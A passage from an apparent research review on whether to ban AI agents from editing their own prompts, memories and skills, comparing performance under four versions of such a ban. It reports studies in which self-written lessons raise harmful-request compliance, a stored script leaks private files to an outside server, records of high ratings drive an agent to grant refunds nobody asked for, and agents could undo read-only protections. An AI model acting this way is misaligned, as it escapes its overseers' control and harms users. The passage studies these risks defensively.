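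That experiment covers one agent and one model, and a longer prompt alone might explain part of the drop. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with agents that learned only from harmless tasks. With a frozen memory of workflows from Agent Workflow Memory, all seven models carried out more harmful requests on all three safety benchmarks, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

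The researchers then repeated the test with ReasoningBank and added a control that replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the agents carried out on BrowserART, a safety benchmark for web agents.

| Model | No memory | With lessons | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
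| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the lessons therefore matters much more than their length. The lessons describe how to complete tasks but seldom cover when to refuse them. When the researchers added records of refusals to the memory, GPT-4o carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless ones.

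Part of the increase comes from the agent becoming more competent. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues read the cases in which memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household simulation, between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, happened mainly because the stored examples corrected the format of the agent's output. A formatting error had previously stopped the agent from finishing the harmful task, so the earlier response was safe only by accident.

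Zhang, Shen and colleagues found the same pattern with skills in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026). They tested five smaller models, including GPT-5.4 nano, and measured how often an agent took at least one unsafe action after a harmful request. Skills written from successful harmless tasks raised this rate in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 10.3 points on average. Success on harmless tasks rose by the same amount. Another 100 rounds of revision, guided only by harmless tasks, added 9.6 points to success and 4.9 points to the rate of unsafe actions.

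These results concern agents that receive harmful requests, but most users make ordinary ones. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills can also cause harm when the request is ordinary. An agent worked through 18 tasks, half of them malicious, and updated its skills after every three. It then did three harmless tasks in a new session, with only the skill library carried over. In one example, a user has the agent write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside server, and asks it to save the script as the team's standard. Later, a user asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the one that leaks the files.

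All 21 combinations of agent and learning method produced unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. The share of harmless tasks that ended in harm ranged from zero to 31%. When the researchers replaced the malicious practice tasks with harmless ones, the average share fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. So experience from harmless work seems to make agents more willing to carry out a harmful request, but it rarely led them to do harm unasked. Every combination used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the exact rates may not hold for other models.

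The more serious worry behind a ban is that an agent will develop a new goal, and none of these experiments shows that happening. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) showed that an unwanted goal could pass from one agent to a later one through stored notes, even though the first agent could not edit the system prompt. The researchers had induced that goal through the first agent's prompt, and whether agents develop such goals through ordinary work is a separate question.

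### Four versions of the ban

A rule against self-editing could cover very different things:

- Under the narrow ban, the agent may not change its goal statement or system prompt.
- Under the broad ban, the agent may store no self-written guidance between tasks, but it may keep raw records.
- Under the total ban, nothing from one task may reach the next.
- Under the approval rule, self-written guidance takes effect only after a person has reviewed it.

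The table applies each version to the main methods.

| Method | Narrow ban | Broad ban | Total ban | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Allowed | Allowed, if a retry is part of the same task | Allowed, if a retry is part of the same task | A person reviews each reflection before the retry |
| ExpeL | Allowed, unless adding rules to the task description counts as changing the goal | Rules forbidden, stored trajectories allowed | Rules and trajectories forbidden | A person reviews the finished list once |
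| Agent Workflow Memory | Allowed, if the workflows stay out of the system prompt | Model-written workflows forbidden | Forbidden | One review for fixed workflows, repeated reviews if the memory keeps growing |
| Skill libraries | Allowed | Forbidden, in code or in text | Forbidden | A person reviews each new or revised skill |

The narrow ban would stop GEPA, which rewrites part of the system prompt, and would bar Meta-Harness from editing the same text. It would not affect most other methods. The broad ban would affect skill libraries most, because a program the agent wrote and tested is still self-written guidance. It would probably allow the version of Agent Workflow Memory in which a fixed program filters old trajectories and no model writes anything.

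### Where the system prompt ends

A ban that covers only the system prompt would forbid ReasoningBank from adding its lessons there but allow ExpeL to add similar rules to the task description. It would also forbid a harmless note about a user's preferred date format if the scaffold stored it in the system prompt.

The opposite error, a ban that covers too little, is more worrying. *MicroVerse* (2026) describes simulated agents whose system prompt never changes. Each agent also has a profile containing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, which it can rewrite when it reflects. The scaffold includes this profile in a separate prompt before every decision. A ban that covered only the system prompt would let these agents rewrite their own goals. The narrow ban defined here would prevent this because it also covers the goal statement, wherever it is stored.

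Protecting the goal statement leaves other text that influences the agent open to change. In a preliminary experiment, *Layered Mutability* (2026) gave an agent a new self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let it build up memory while using it. Restoring the original, more cautious description did not restore the original behaviour while the memory remained. The experiment had only five tasks, so it is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a memory file can undo the effect of a protected prompt.

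A ban could instead cover any text that changes what the agent aims for or what it may do. This would fit the ban's purpose more closely, but someone would have to judge each entry. For example, a lesson to skip confirmation pages because they waste time looks like advice about speed, but on a banking website it could remove the last check before a payment.

The ban also has to specify who counts as making the edit, since the scaffold usually inserts the model's text into the prompt. A rule that forbids "the agent" to change its prompt might not cover this unless the agent is defined to include the scaffold.

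### What raw records carry over

A trajectory includes the agent's own reasoning as well as a record of what happened, so it can contain advice. An agent that writes "next time, check the first desk" in the middle of a task will read that lesson later if the scaffold retrieves the trajectory. This weakens the broad ban's assumption that a record of what happened influences an agent less than advice does.

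Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared the two forms directly by showing a Qwen3-30B agent either skills or the original trajectories from which a model had written those skills. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action.

| Safety benchmark | No memory | Original trajectories | Skills written from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench, household tasks | 71.3% | 70.7% | 86.7% |
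| AgentHarm, tasks with online tools | 22.8% | 24.8% | 30.7% |
| LPS-Bench, computer tasks | 53.8% | 60.0% | 66.2% |

Trajectories raised the rate by an average of 2.5 points, and skills raised it by an average of 11.9. This is the best available evidence that the broad ban would remove a real risk and that raw records are the safer form of memory. But it comes from one small model, and the 6.2-point rise with trajectories on LPS-Bench is about four of 65 requests.

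Records can do more damage when they contain misleading feedback. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in which an agent could see past actions and the ratings they had earned. In one, the records showed high ratings after refunds, and a service agent began offering refunds that customers had not asked for. Across seven models, the agents acted against the interests of users or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the records. The researchers wrote the records by hand to contain a tempting shortcut, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary records would mislead an agent.

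In a simulation, the records built up over 100 rounds of customer service. The agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds, then worsened abruptly after it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

A stricter broad ban could require the scaffold to delete the agent's reasoning and keep only observations, actions and outcomes. The agent could then no longer leave itself advice in its reasoning, but it could still leave advice in any message or file it wrote during the task. Deleting the reasoning would not prevent the refund problem, because the pattern is in the actions and ratings.

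### Reflections that the agent discards

A reflection that an agent uses within one task and then discards does not count as an edit under the narrow, broad or total ban, because it doesn't change the goal or the system prompt and doesn't carry over to the next task. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction between temporary notes and lasting changes. But the approval rule, read literally, would require a person to read every reflection before a retry, so a workable version would exempt notes that the scaffold deletes when the task ends.

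The exemption depends on what counts as one task. Reflexion resets the environment between attempts, but the user's request stays the same, so it is reasonable to treat all the attempts as one task. An agent that manages a company's inbox for a month is harder to classify. If the whole month is one task, the agent could collect a large set of private rules without breaking even the total ban. The ban could prevent this by counting a task as finished when the agent completes or abandons a request, or after a fixed time.

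### What a reviewer can and cannot see

The approval rule appears to solve many of these problems, because a person can reject a bad lesson wherever the agent stores it. A reviewer would have a good chance of spotting a skill that sends private files to an outside server. But the skills that Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested describe ordinary procedures, such as how to upload a file, and become a problem only when someone makes a harmful request.

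Expert-curated skills also raised the rate of unsafe actions, by 12.7 points, slightly more than the agents' own skills did. Reading a skill is therefore not enough to show that it is safe. A reviewer would also have to run the agent with and without the skill on requests it should refuse, and compare the results.

Software can do some of this work. Mao and colleagues built a checker that removes unsafe steps from new skills and ranks risky ones lower when the agent looks for a skill. The checker reduced the share of tasks with harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0% with two learning methods on the agent OpenClaw, but the agent also completed fewer tasks.

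Another approach is to leave the guidance alone and check each action before the agent carries it out. Zhang, Shen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-30B. In an agent with skills, the checks cut the share of harmful AgentHarm requests that led to an unsafe action from 30.7% to 6.9%, compared with 22.8% for an agent with neither skills nor checks. On household tasks, the share was still 44.0% with checks. Unlike a ban on self-editing, which addresses only one cause of harmful actions, such checks address them whatever their cause.

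### What agents in use can already write

Agents in use in 2026 differ in who writes their skill files. Mao and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes has a built-in background review that writes skills to a folder without a separate request from the user. This feature raised the share of malicious tasks that Hermes completed from 43.6% to 72.4%. For the other three agents, the researchers added outside learning methods and used test software to put the resulting skills where each agent looks for them. The tests therefore show that these three agents can use self-written skills, but not whether they write any by default.

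Either a developer or the agent may write context files such as AGENTS.md. A file that a person requested, read and saved would satisfy the approval rule, but it would still break the broad ban if the agent wrote it and used it on later tasks.

An agent with command-line access can edit any file that its user account can edit, including its own instructions, whatever the file is called, unless the scaffold or operating system prevents it. A user can freeze the agent's memory by giving it read-only access to its instruction and skill folders, whatever the product's default settings. That protection fails if the agent can change the permissions back or store notes in another folder that it will read later.

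## How much of the gain would survive each version of the ban?

None of the studies described so far imposed a ban as such. Several did compare self-written guidance with raw records alone, which is close to what the broad ban would allow. Their results give a rough estimate of the surviving share, the part of a method's gain that an agent would keep:

surviving share = (score under the ban − baseline) / (score with the full method − baseline)

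The baseline is the agent's score without memory. A share of 100% means the agent keeps the full gain under the ban, and a higher share means it does better without the forbidden text. A negative share means the agent does worse with what remains than with no memory. When the full method gains only a point or two, dividing by that gain turns noise into large percentages.

### What raw records keep on their own

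On ALFWorld, ExpeL succeeded on 40.3% of tasks without memory, 54.5% with stored trajectories alone and 59.0% with trajectories and rules. The share of the gain that survives without the rules is therefore (54.5 − 40.3) / (59.0 − 40.3), or 76%. On HotpotQA, the same calculation gives 3 / 11, or 27%. The table lists the shares for other methods.

| Method and test | Acting model | Baseline | Raw records | Full method | Surviving share |
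|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL, ALFWorld | GPT-3.5 | 40.3% | 54.5% | 59.0% | 76% |
| ExpeL, HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 28% | 31% | 39% | 27% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, WebArena | GPT-4 or GPT-4o | 23.5% | 35.6% | 35.5% | 101% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, Mind2Web steps | GPT-4 | 36.2% | 43.4% | 45.1% | 81% |
| ReasoningBank, WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% | 14% |
| ReasoningBank, SWE-Bench-Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 53.4% | 57.4% | −18% |
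| ContinualSkillBench, three fields | GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7 | 46.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 101% |

The shares are less precise than they look. If ExpeL's agent had answered two more of the 100 HotpotQA questions with records alone, its share would have been 45%. The shares also measure slightly different things. In ExpeL and ContinualSkillBench, the full method includes the records, so the share measures what the guidance adds to them. In the other two methods, the guidance replaces the records.

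The two WebArena results are hard to reconcile, since records preserved all of the gain in one study and 14% in the other. In the first, a fixed program filtered the records using template labels, while in the second the scaffold only retrieved similar past trajectories. The models also differed, but the contrast suggests that the loss from a broad ban depends heavily on how well software selects and trims the records.

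### Agents that store only their successes

An agent can improve a great deal without writing any lessons if it has enough practice. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o mini. The agent starts with a few examples from people, works through practice tasks and stores every successful trajectory. On a new task, the scaffold retrieves the most similar examples when the agent plans, and again at each step.

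| Test | Human examples only | With all of the agent's successes | With the best selection of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 73% | 89% | 93% |
| InterCode-SQL, database queries | 75% | 79% | 82% |
| Wordcraft, combining elements to make new ones | 55% | 64% | 72% |

The last column shows the best result from several ways of selecting trajectories. One of these gives each trajectory a value:

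Q = Σ(oᵢ × fᵢ) / Σfᵢ

Here oᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded on task *i* and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ is how often the agent retrieved the trajectory during that task. A trajectory scores well if the agent tends to succeed on tasks where it retrieves that trajectory. The scaffold builds five databases in parallel and keeps the highest-scoring trajectory for each practice task. Another method periodically replaces the worst of the five databases with a copy of the best.

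Both methods only calculate and copy, so the broad ban would allow them. They make practice about five times as expensive but don't raise the cost of a new task.

Selection helps because a successful trajectory can still contain bad decisions, which a later attempt may imitate. Sarukkai and colleagues also found that identical procedures produced databases of noticeably different quality. Raw records have their own feedback loop, because an early success influences how the agent solves later tasks, and those solutions then enter the database.

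The study also compares these results with AutoGuide and AutoManual, two methods that write rules. On ALFWorld, the agent that stored every success reached 84% with 100 practice tasks and needed 3,500 to reach 89%. AutoGuide's reported score was 79%, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. AutoManual reached 91% after 36 practice tasks when it used GPT-4 Turbo alongside GPT-4o mini, but 72% with GPT-4o mini alone.

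Written rules may therefore greatly reduce the practice an agent needs if a strong model writes them. The comparison is imperfect because the scaffolds differ and AutoManual relies on observations and actions that people designed for the benchmark.

A stricter version of the broad ban, which removes the agent's reasoning from its records, would affect this method more. The stored trajectories include the agent's plans and reasoning, which the scaffold uses to search them. The experiments don't show how well the method would work without the plans and reasoning.

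### Guidance written for one task and then discarded

Under the broad ban, an agent may still write guidance for the task in front of it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested this arrangement, which they call Anti-Persistence. It is the closest study to a direct test of the broad ban. For each task, the scaffold goes through these steps:

1. It finds up to ten similar past attempts in a log of the kind of help the agent used and whether it succeeded.
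2. It chooses between showing the records unchanged, describing action patterns from past successes, writing a plan from past successes, and writing warnings from past failures.
3. It retrieves up to five suitable records, plus one success for contrast if it is writing warnings. Unless the agent is to see the records unchanged, a model turns them into guidance.
4. The agent attempts the task with this help in its system prompt.
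5. The scaffold stores the trajectory and its outcome, and deletes the guidance.

In the usual case, it chooses the kind of help with the highest value of

r + 0.5 × √(ln N / n),

where r is that option's average success on similar tasks, minus a small charge for writing guidance. The average gives more weight to closer matches and recent attempts. N is the number of past attempts consulted, and n is the number that used the option. The second term favours options with little evidence so far.

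In a constructed example, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. In the three recorded failures, one agent tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding, another put a potato on the table before heating it, and a third searched cupboards for a microwave that was already in view. Warnings had worked best on similar tasks, so the model writes three: hold the object first, heat it before placing it, and go straight to the microwave. After the task, the system keeps the trajectory but not the warnings.

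Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared this with memories that stored only records, only self-written guidance, or both. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and tested it on 134 ALFWorld tasks, 100 WebShop requests and 60 ScienceWorld tasks. They repeated the experiment three times. The table gives the three benchmarks equal weight in its averages.

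| Model | No memory | Records only | Stored guidance only | Both stored | Records with temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 24.0% | 35.6% | 33.0% | 25.3% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44.5% | 59.6% | 52.3% | 55.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 53.4% | 65.2% | 61.6% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Average | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

If the full method means storing both records and guidance, storing records alone produces 148% of its gain, and adding temporary guidance raises that to 222%. On these averages, the agent would perform better under a broad ban.

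The results differed greatly between models, which the average doesn't show. With Gemma, the strongest of the three, storing both records and guidance did better than storing records alone on WebShop and ScienceWorld, and slightly worse on ALFWorld. Records alone kept 83% of the gain from storing both, and temporary guidance kept 104%. The harm from stored guidance was greatest with Llama, the weakest model, and absent with Gemma.

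Some of Llama's results look more like a breakdown than the effect of bad advice. With both kinds of memory on ScienceWorld, it averaged only 1.15 model calls per task, so it must have stopped almost immediately on most of them. Excluding Llama, storing records alone keeps 109% of the gain from storing both, so there is almost no difference between them.

### How errors return through stored rules

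Wang, Panaganti and Zhou argue that a bad rule can return after someone deletes it. Suppose an agent stores the rule that cups are usually in drawers. On later tasks it opens the drawers first, and its trajectories record this. If someone then deletes the rule, a model that reads those trajectories may again conclude that the agent should start with the drawers. The researchers call this error reproduction. Temporary guidance can cause it too, because it also influences the trajectories the agent keeps, even though the agent doesn't read the guidance itself on later tasks.

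The check for this effect flagged a piece of stored guidance if test attempts that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than attempts without it. In most of the six settings, new guidance was more likely to be flagged if it came from trajectories that flagged guidance had influenced. The largest gap was 55 points, with Llama on ALFWorld.

This is weak evidence that errors reproduce. An agent may retrieve some guidance mainly on hard tasks, which would make good advice look harmful. The researchers also do not have the group sizes and did not recheck the totals against the detailed logs.

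A more direct experiment kept the method for writing guidance the same and changed only whether the agent stored the result for later tasks.

| Model and test | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% | 6.7 |

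Discarding the guidance worked better in all four cases, though the advantage was again much smaller with the stronger model. The experiment didn't include Gemma, the model for which storing both kinds of memory had worked best.

Good stored guidance can still help. In another experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for AppWorld, one correct and one containing a wrong rule. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of 30 tasks without skills, 40% with the correct skills (about five more tasks) and 20% with the faulty ones (about one fewer). These results support checking what an agent stores at least as much as they support storing nothing.

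### How much the result depends on its settings

The benefit of temporary guidance over plain records is less certain than it appears from the main averages. The researchers reported test scores for Qwen3-Coder-Next under eight alternatives to the default settings, varying how many records the agent retrieved, how many past attempts it consulted and how quickly old results lost weight.

On ALFWorld, the alternatives to the default settings scored between 86.0% and 92.0%, compared with 84.4% for records alone. On WebShop, only the default settings beat records alone, by 54.0% to 50.7%, while the alternatives scored between 44.7% and 50.0%. If the researchers chose the defaults after seeing the test scores, the main results overstate what a developer could expect.

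The agent's ALFWorld score also varied sharply with one setting, the amount by which each step back in the log reduced a result's weight. The agent scored 88.7% with no reduction, 96.0% with a reduction of 0.2%, and 87.3% with a reduction of 1%. A rise and fall this sharp over such a small range may be partly chance.

The three models are also much less capable than frontier models, and the researchers were testing their own design. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that weaker agents can do without stored guidance than that temporary guidance is the best replacement.

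### Skills rewritten for the task at hand

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports results with a stronger model. The agent searched 34,198 skills collected from public code repositories for up to five that might help with its task. The skills did not come from the agent's own experience, so the study tests when to adapt guidance rather than whether to learn from past tasks.

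The researchers compared two ways of improving the retrieved skills. In the first, a model improved each skill in advance, without seeing the task. It invented requests the skill might help with, ran an agent on them with and without the skill, and revised the skill. In the second, an agent with no access to the benchmark's tests read the actual task, tried to solve it, judged its own result and wrote a new set of skills for that task. It could combine useful parts of several skills and drop the rest.

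The table shows pass rates for Claude Opus 4.6 on SkillsBench and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The researchers added SkillsBench's curated skills to the collection in one condition and removed them in another.

| Skills | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SkillsBench, curated skills in the collection | SkillsBench, curated skills removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
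| Retrieved, unchanged | 61.4% | 40.1% | 38.4% |
| Improved in advance | 63.3% | 42.0% | 37.4% |
| Rewritten for the task | 65.5% | 48.2% | 37.9% |

Rewriting skills for the task worked better than improving them in advance, but only when the collection contained something relevant. Neither method helped Opus 4.6 when the curated skills were removed. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting amplifies the knowledge already in the skills and creates little new knowledge. An agent that works from its own records would probably face the same limit.

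Across three models and three conditions, rewriting skills for the task raised the pass rate in seven of nine cases. The worst result was on SkillsBench with the curated skills in the collection, where Kimi K2.5's pass rate fell from 33.5% to 26.7%. The method includes a trial attempt at the task, which takes time and could help on its own. To separate the effect of the attempt from that of the rewriting, the researchers would have had to give another agent the same attempt without letting it rewrite any skills.

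### The narrow ban

The narrow ban should remove very little of the gain, because methods that use the system prompt, such as ReasoningBank and Anti-Persistence, could put the same text in the main prompt. A model may give the text less weight there, so the surviving share of the gain could differ somewhat from 100%.

GEPA would lose its whole 4.0-point gain on AppWorld, but developers could instead use ACE, which gained more in the same tests.

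### The broad ban

The loss from the broad ban is the hardest to estimate, since the shares in the first table range from −18% to 101%. Records work best when new tasks repeat old sequences of actions, as on ALFWorld, or when the model can read its whole history, as in ContinualSkillBench. They work worst when trajectories are long and only a small part is relevant, as in software repair.

Hippo's gains are the clearest example of what strong models could lose under the ban. Its stored lessons added 7.0 to 8.7 points, including with GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent under the ban could keep all its attempts and compare them whenever a similar task came up, but it would have to repeat a comparison that Hippo makes once.

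Temporary guidance need not take much extra work. In the experiments of Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, it took an average of 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for records alone. The saving came from Llama, while the other two models needed about 5% more calls with temporary guidance. The difference in price could be larger, because these figures don't measure how much text each call contains.

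Temporary guidance may also bring back some of the risk the ban is meant to remove. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found that skills raised the rate of unsafe actions much more than the trajectories they came from did. A broad ban limits how long a bad instruction lasts, but an agent that turns its records into instructions at the start of each task may be just as exposed while it works. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou measured success and cost, so their results don't settle whether it is.

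### The total ban

The total ban would eliminate the entire gain that ExpeL, Agent Workflow Memory and skill libraries get by learning from earlier tasks. An agent could still improve its results in other ways.

One alternative is to let the agent try each task more than once. In experiments by Sarukkai and colleagues, two attempts at each task with only human examples recovered between 75% and 88% of the gain from storing every success, and three attempts recovered all of it. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so achieving these gains in practice would require a way to recognise the successful attempt.

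Extra attempts don't always make up for losing the lessons an agent has saved. On WebArena's shopping tasks, taking the best of five attempts recovered only 30% of ReasoningBank's gain. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, eight attempts without memory beat one attempt with Hippo.

Switching to a better model can also replace the lost gain. GPT-4o scored 88% on ALFWorld with human examples alone, almost the same as GPT-4o mini with its stored successes. A developer who already uses the strongest model available doesn't have that option.

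Guidance from outside sources would also remain legal. The skills that people curated for SkillsBench do not depend on anything the agent did earlier. The skills that Opus 4.6 found in public repositories and rewrote for each task do not either, so the model's rise from 57.7% to 65.5% on Terminal-Bench would survive even a total ban, provided it discarded the rewritten skills afterwards.

A ban on agent memory could also lead developers to train agents on their records instead. Sarukkai and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on its selected successes rather than showing it those successes as examples. Training raised its score by 23 points on ALFWorld, compared with 20 from the examples, and by 19 points on Wordcraft, compared with 14. On database queries, training added less, 4 points compared with 7. If the ban allowed such training, much of the benefit could return in the model's weights,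 where a person can't read or easily undo what the agent has learned.

### The approval rule

Under the approval rule, the share of the gain that survives depends on what the reviewer rejects and how long the review takes. If a reviewer accepted all of ExpeL's rules before the test, the entire gain would survive, because the list was complete by then. Removing harmful rules could raise the share above 100%, while removing useful ones would lower it.

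The closest measurement comes from Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, who had GPT-5.5 review each new skill that Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote for WebShop before the skill could enter memory. With this screening, Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%, still below the 50.7% it reached with records alone in the main experiment.

In a different setting, the screened skills lowered the success rate from 56.0% to 44.0% when the researchers added them as a frozen layer to the agent that had temporary guidance. Skills can therefore pass a sensible review and still make an agent worse, perhaps because they compete with better advice for the same task. The researchers did not report how much these results varied between runs.

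GPT-5.5 is an imperfect substitute for a human reviewer. It can read every skill at little expense and may judge better than a hurried reviewer what helps a model, but it may also miss what matters to a particular company. The curated skills in SkillsBench are indirect evidence that human selection helps, but picking good skills differs from finding the flaws in an agent's lessons.

The time needed to review lessons varies widely between methods. If a person took five minutes to read and judge each lesson, ExpeL's longest published list, which has 20 rules, would take under two hours. The 665 lessons that ReasoningBank had stored after 400 programming tasks would take about 55 hours, and Hippo's 83 would take about seven. Testing each lesson on requests the agent should refuse would take more time.

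Delaying approval of edits would also reduce the gain. Agent Workflow Memory made most of its progress on the map site within about 40 tasks. If a reviewer approved new workflows only after every 100 tasks, the agent would get no help from them when it had been learning fastest.

### When a frozen memory is enough

Reviewing a finished memory once and then freezing it would avoid most of that delay and work. Two studies compare a frozen memory with one that changes during the test. The share in the table is the gain from the frozen memory divided by the gain from the changing one.

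| Test | No guidance | Frozen | Changing | Share kept by frozen memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, AppWorld, normal tasks | 63.7% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 192% |
| ACE, AppWorld, harder tasks | 41.5% | 54.4% | 66.0% | 53% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, familiar websites | 36.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% | 120% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, new websites | 30.1% | 33.7% | 33.9% | 95% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, new domains | 26.4% | 32.6% | 35.5% | 68% |

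The ACE figures are for playbooks built without reference answers, and ACE's changing playbook started from the practice version. In the workflow study, only the frozen memory used human demonstrations, which gives it an advantage on familiar websites.

In both studies, freezing didn't reduce the gain on familiar work, but it removed between a third and a half of the gain on the least familiar work. A task can be unfamiliar even when the website is familiar. Wang and colleagues mention that Mind2Web's practice examples for Amazon covered shopping, while some test tasks were about applying for a job there. Workflows for buying products are of little use for job applications.

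A frozen memory also becomes outdated when the environment changes, just as the sorting function from WebArena's simulated shop failed on Target's website. The agent usually detected such mismatches, but an agent that relied more on its instructions would need someone to update them whenever the site changed.
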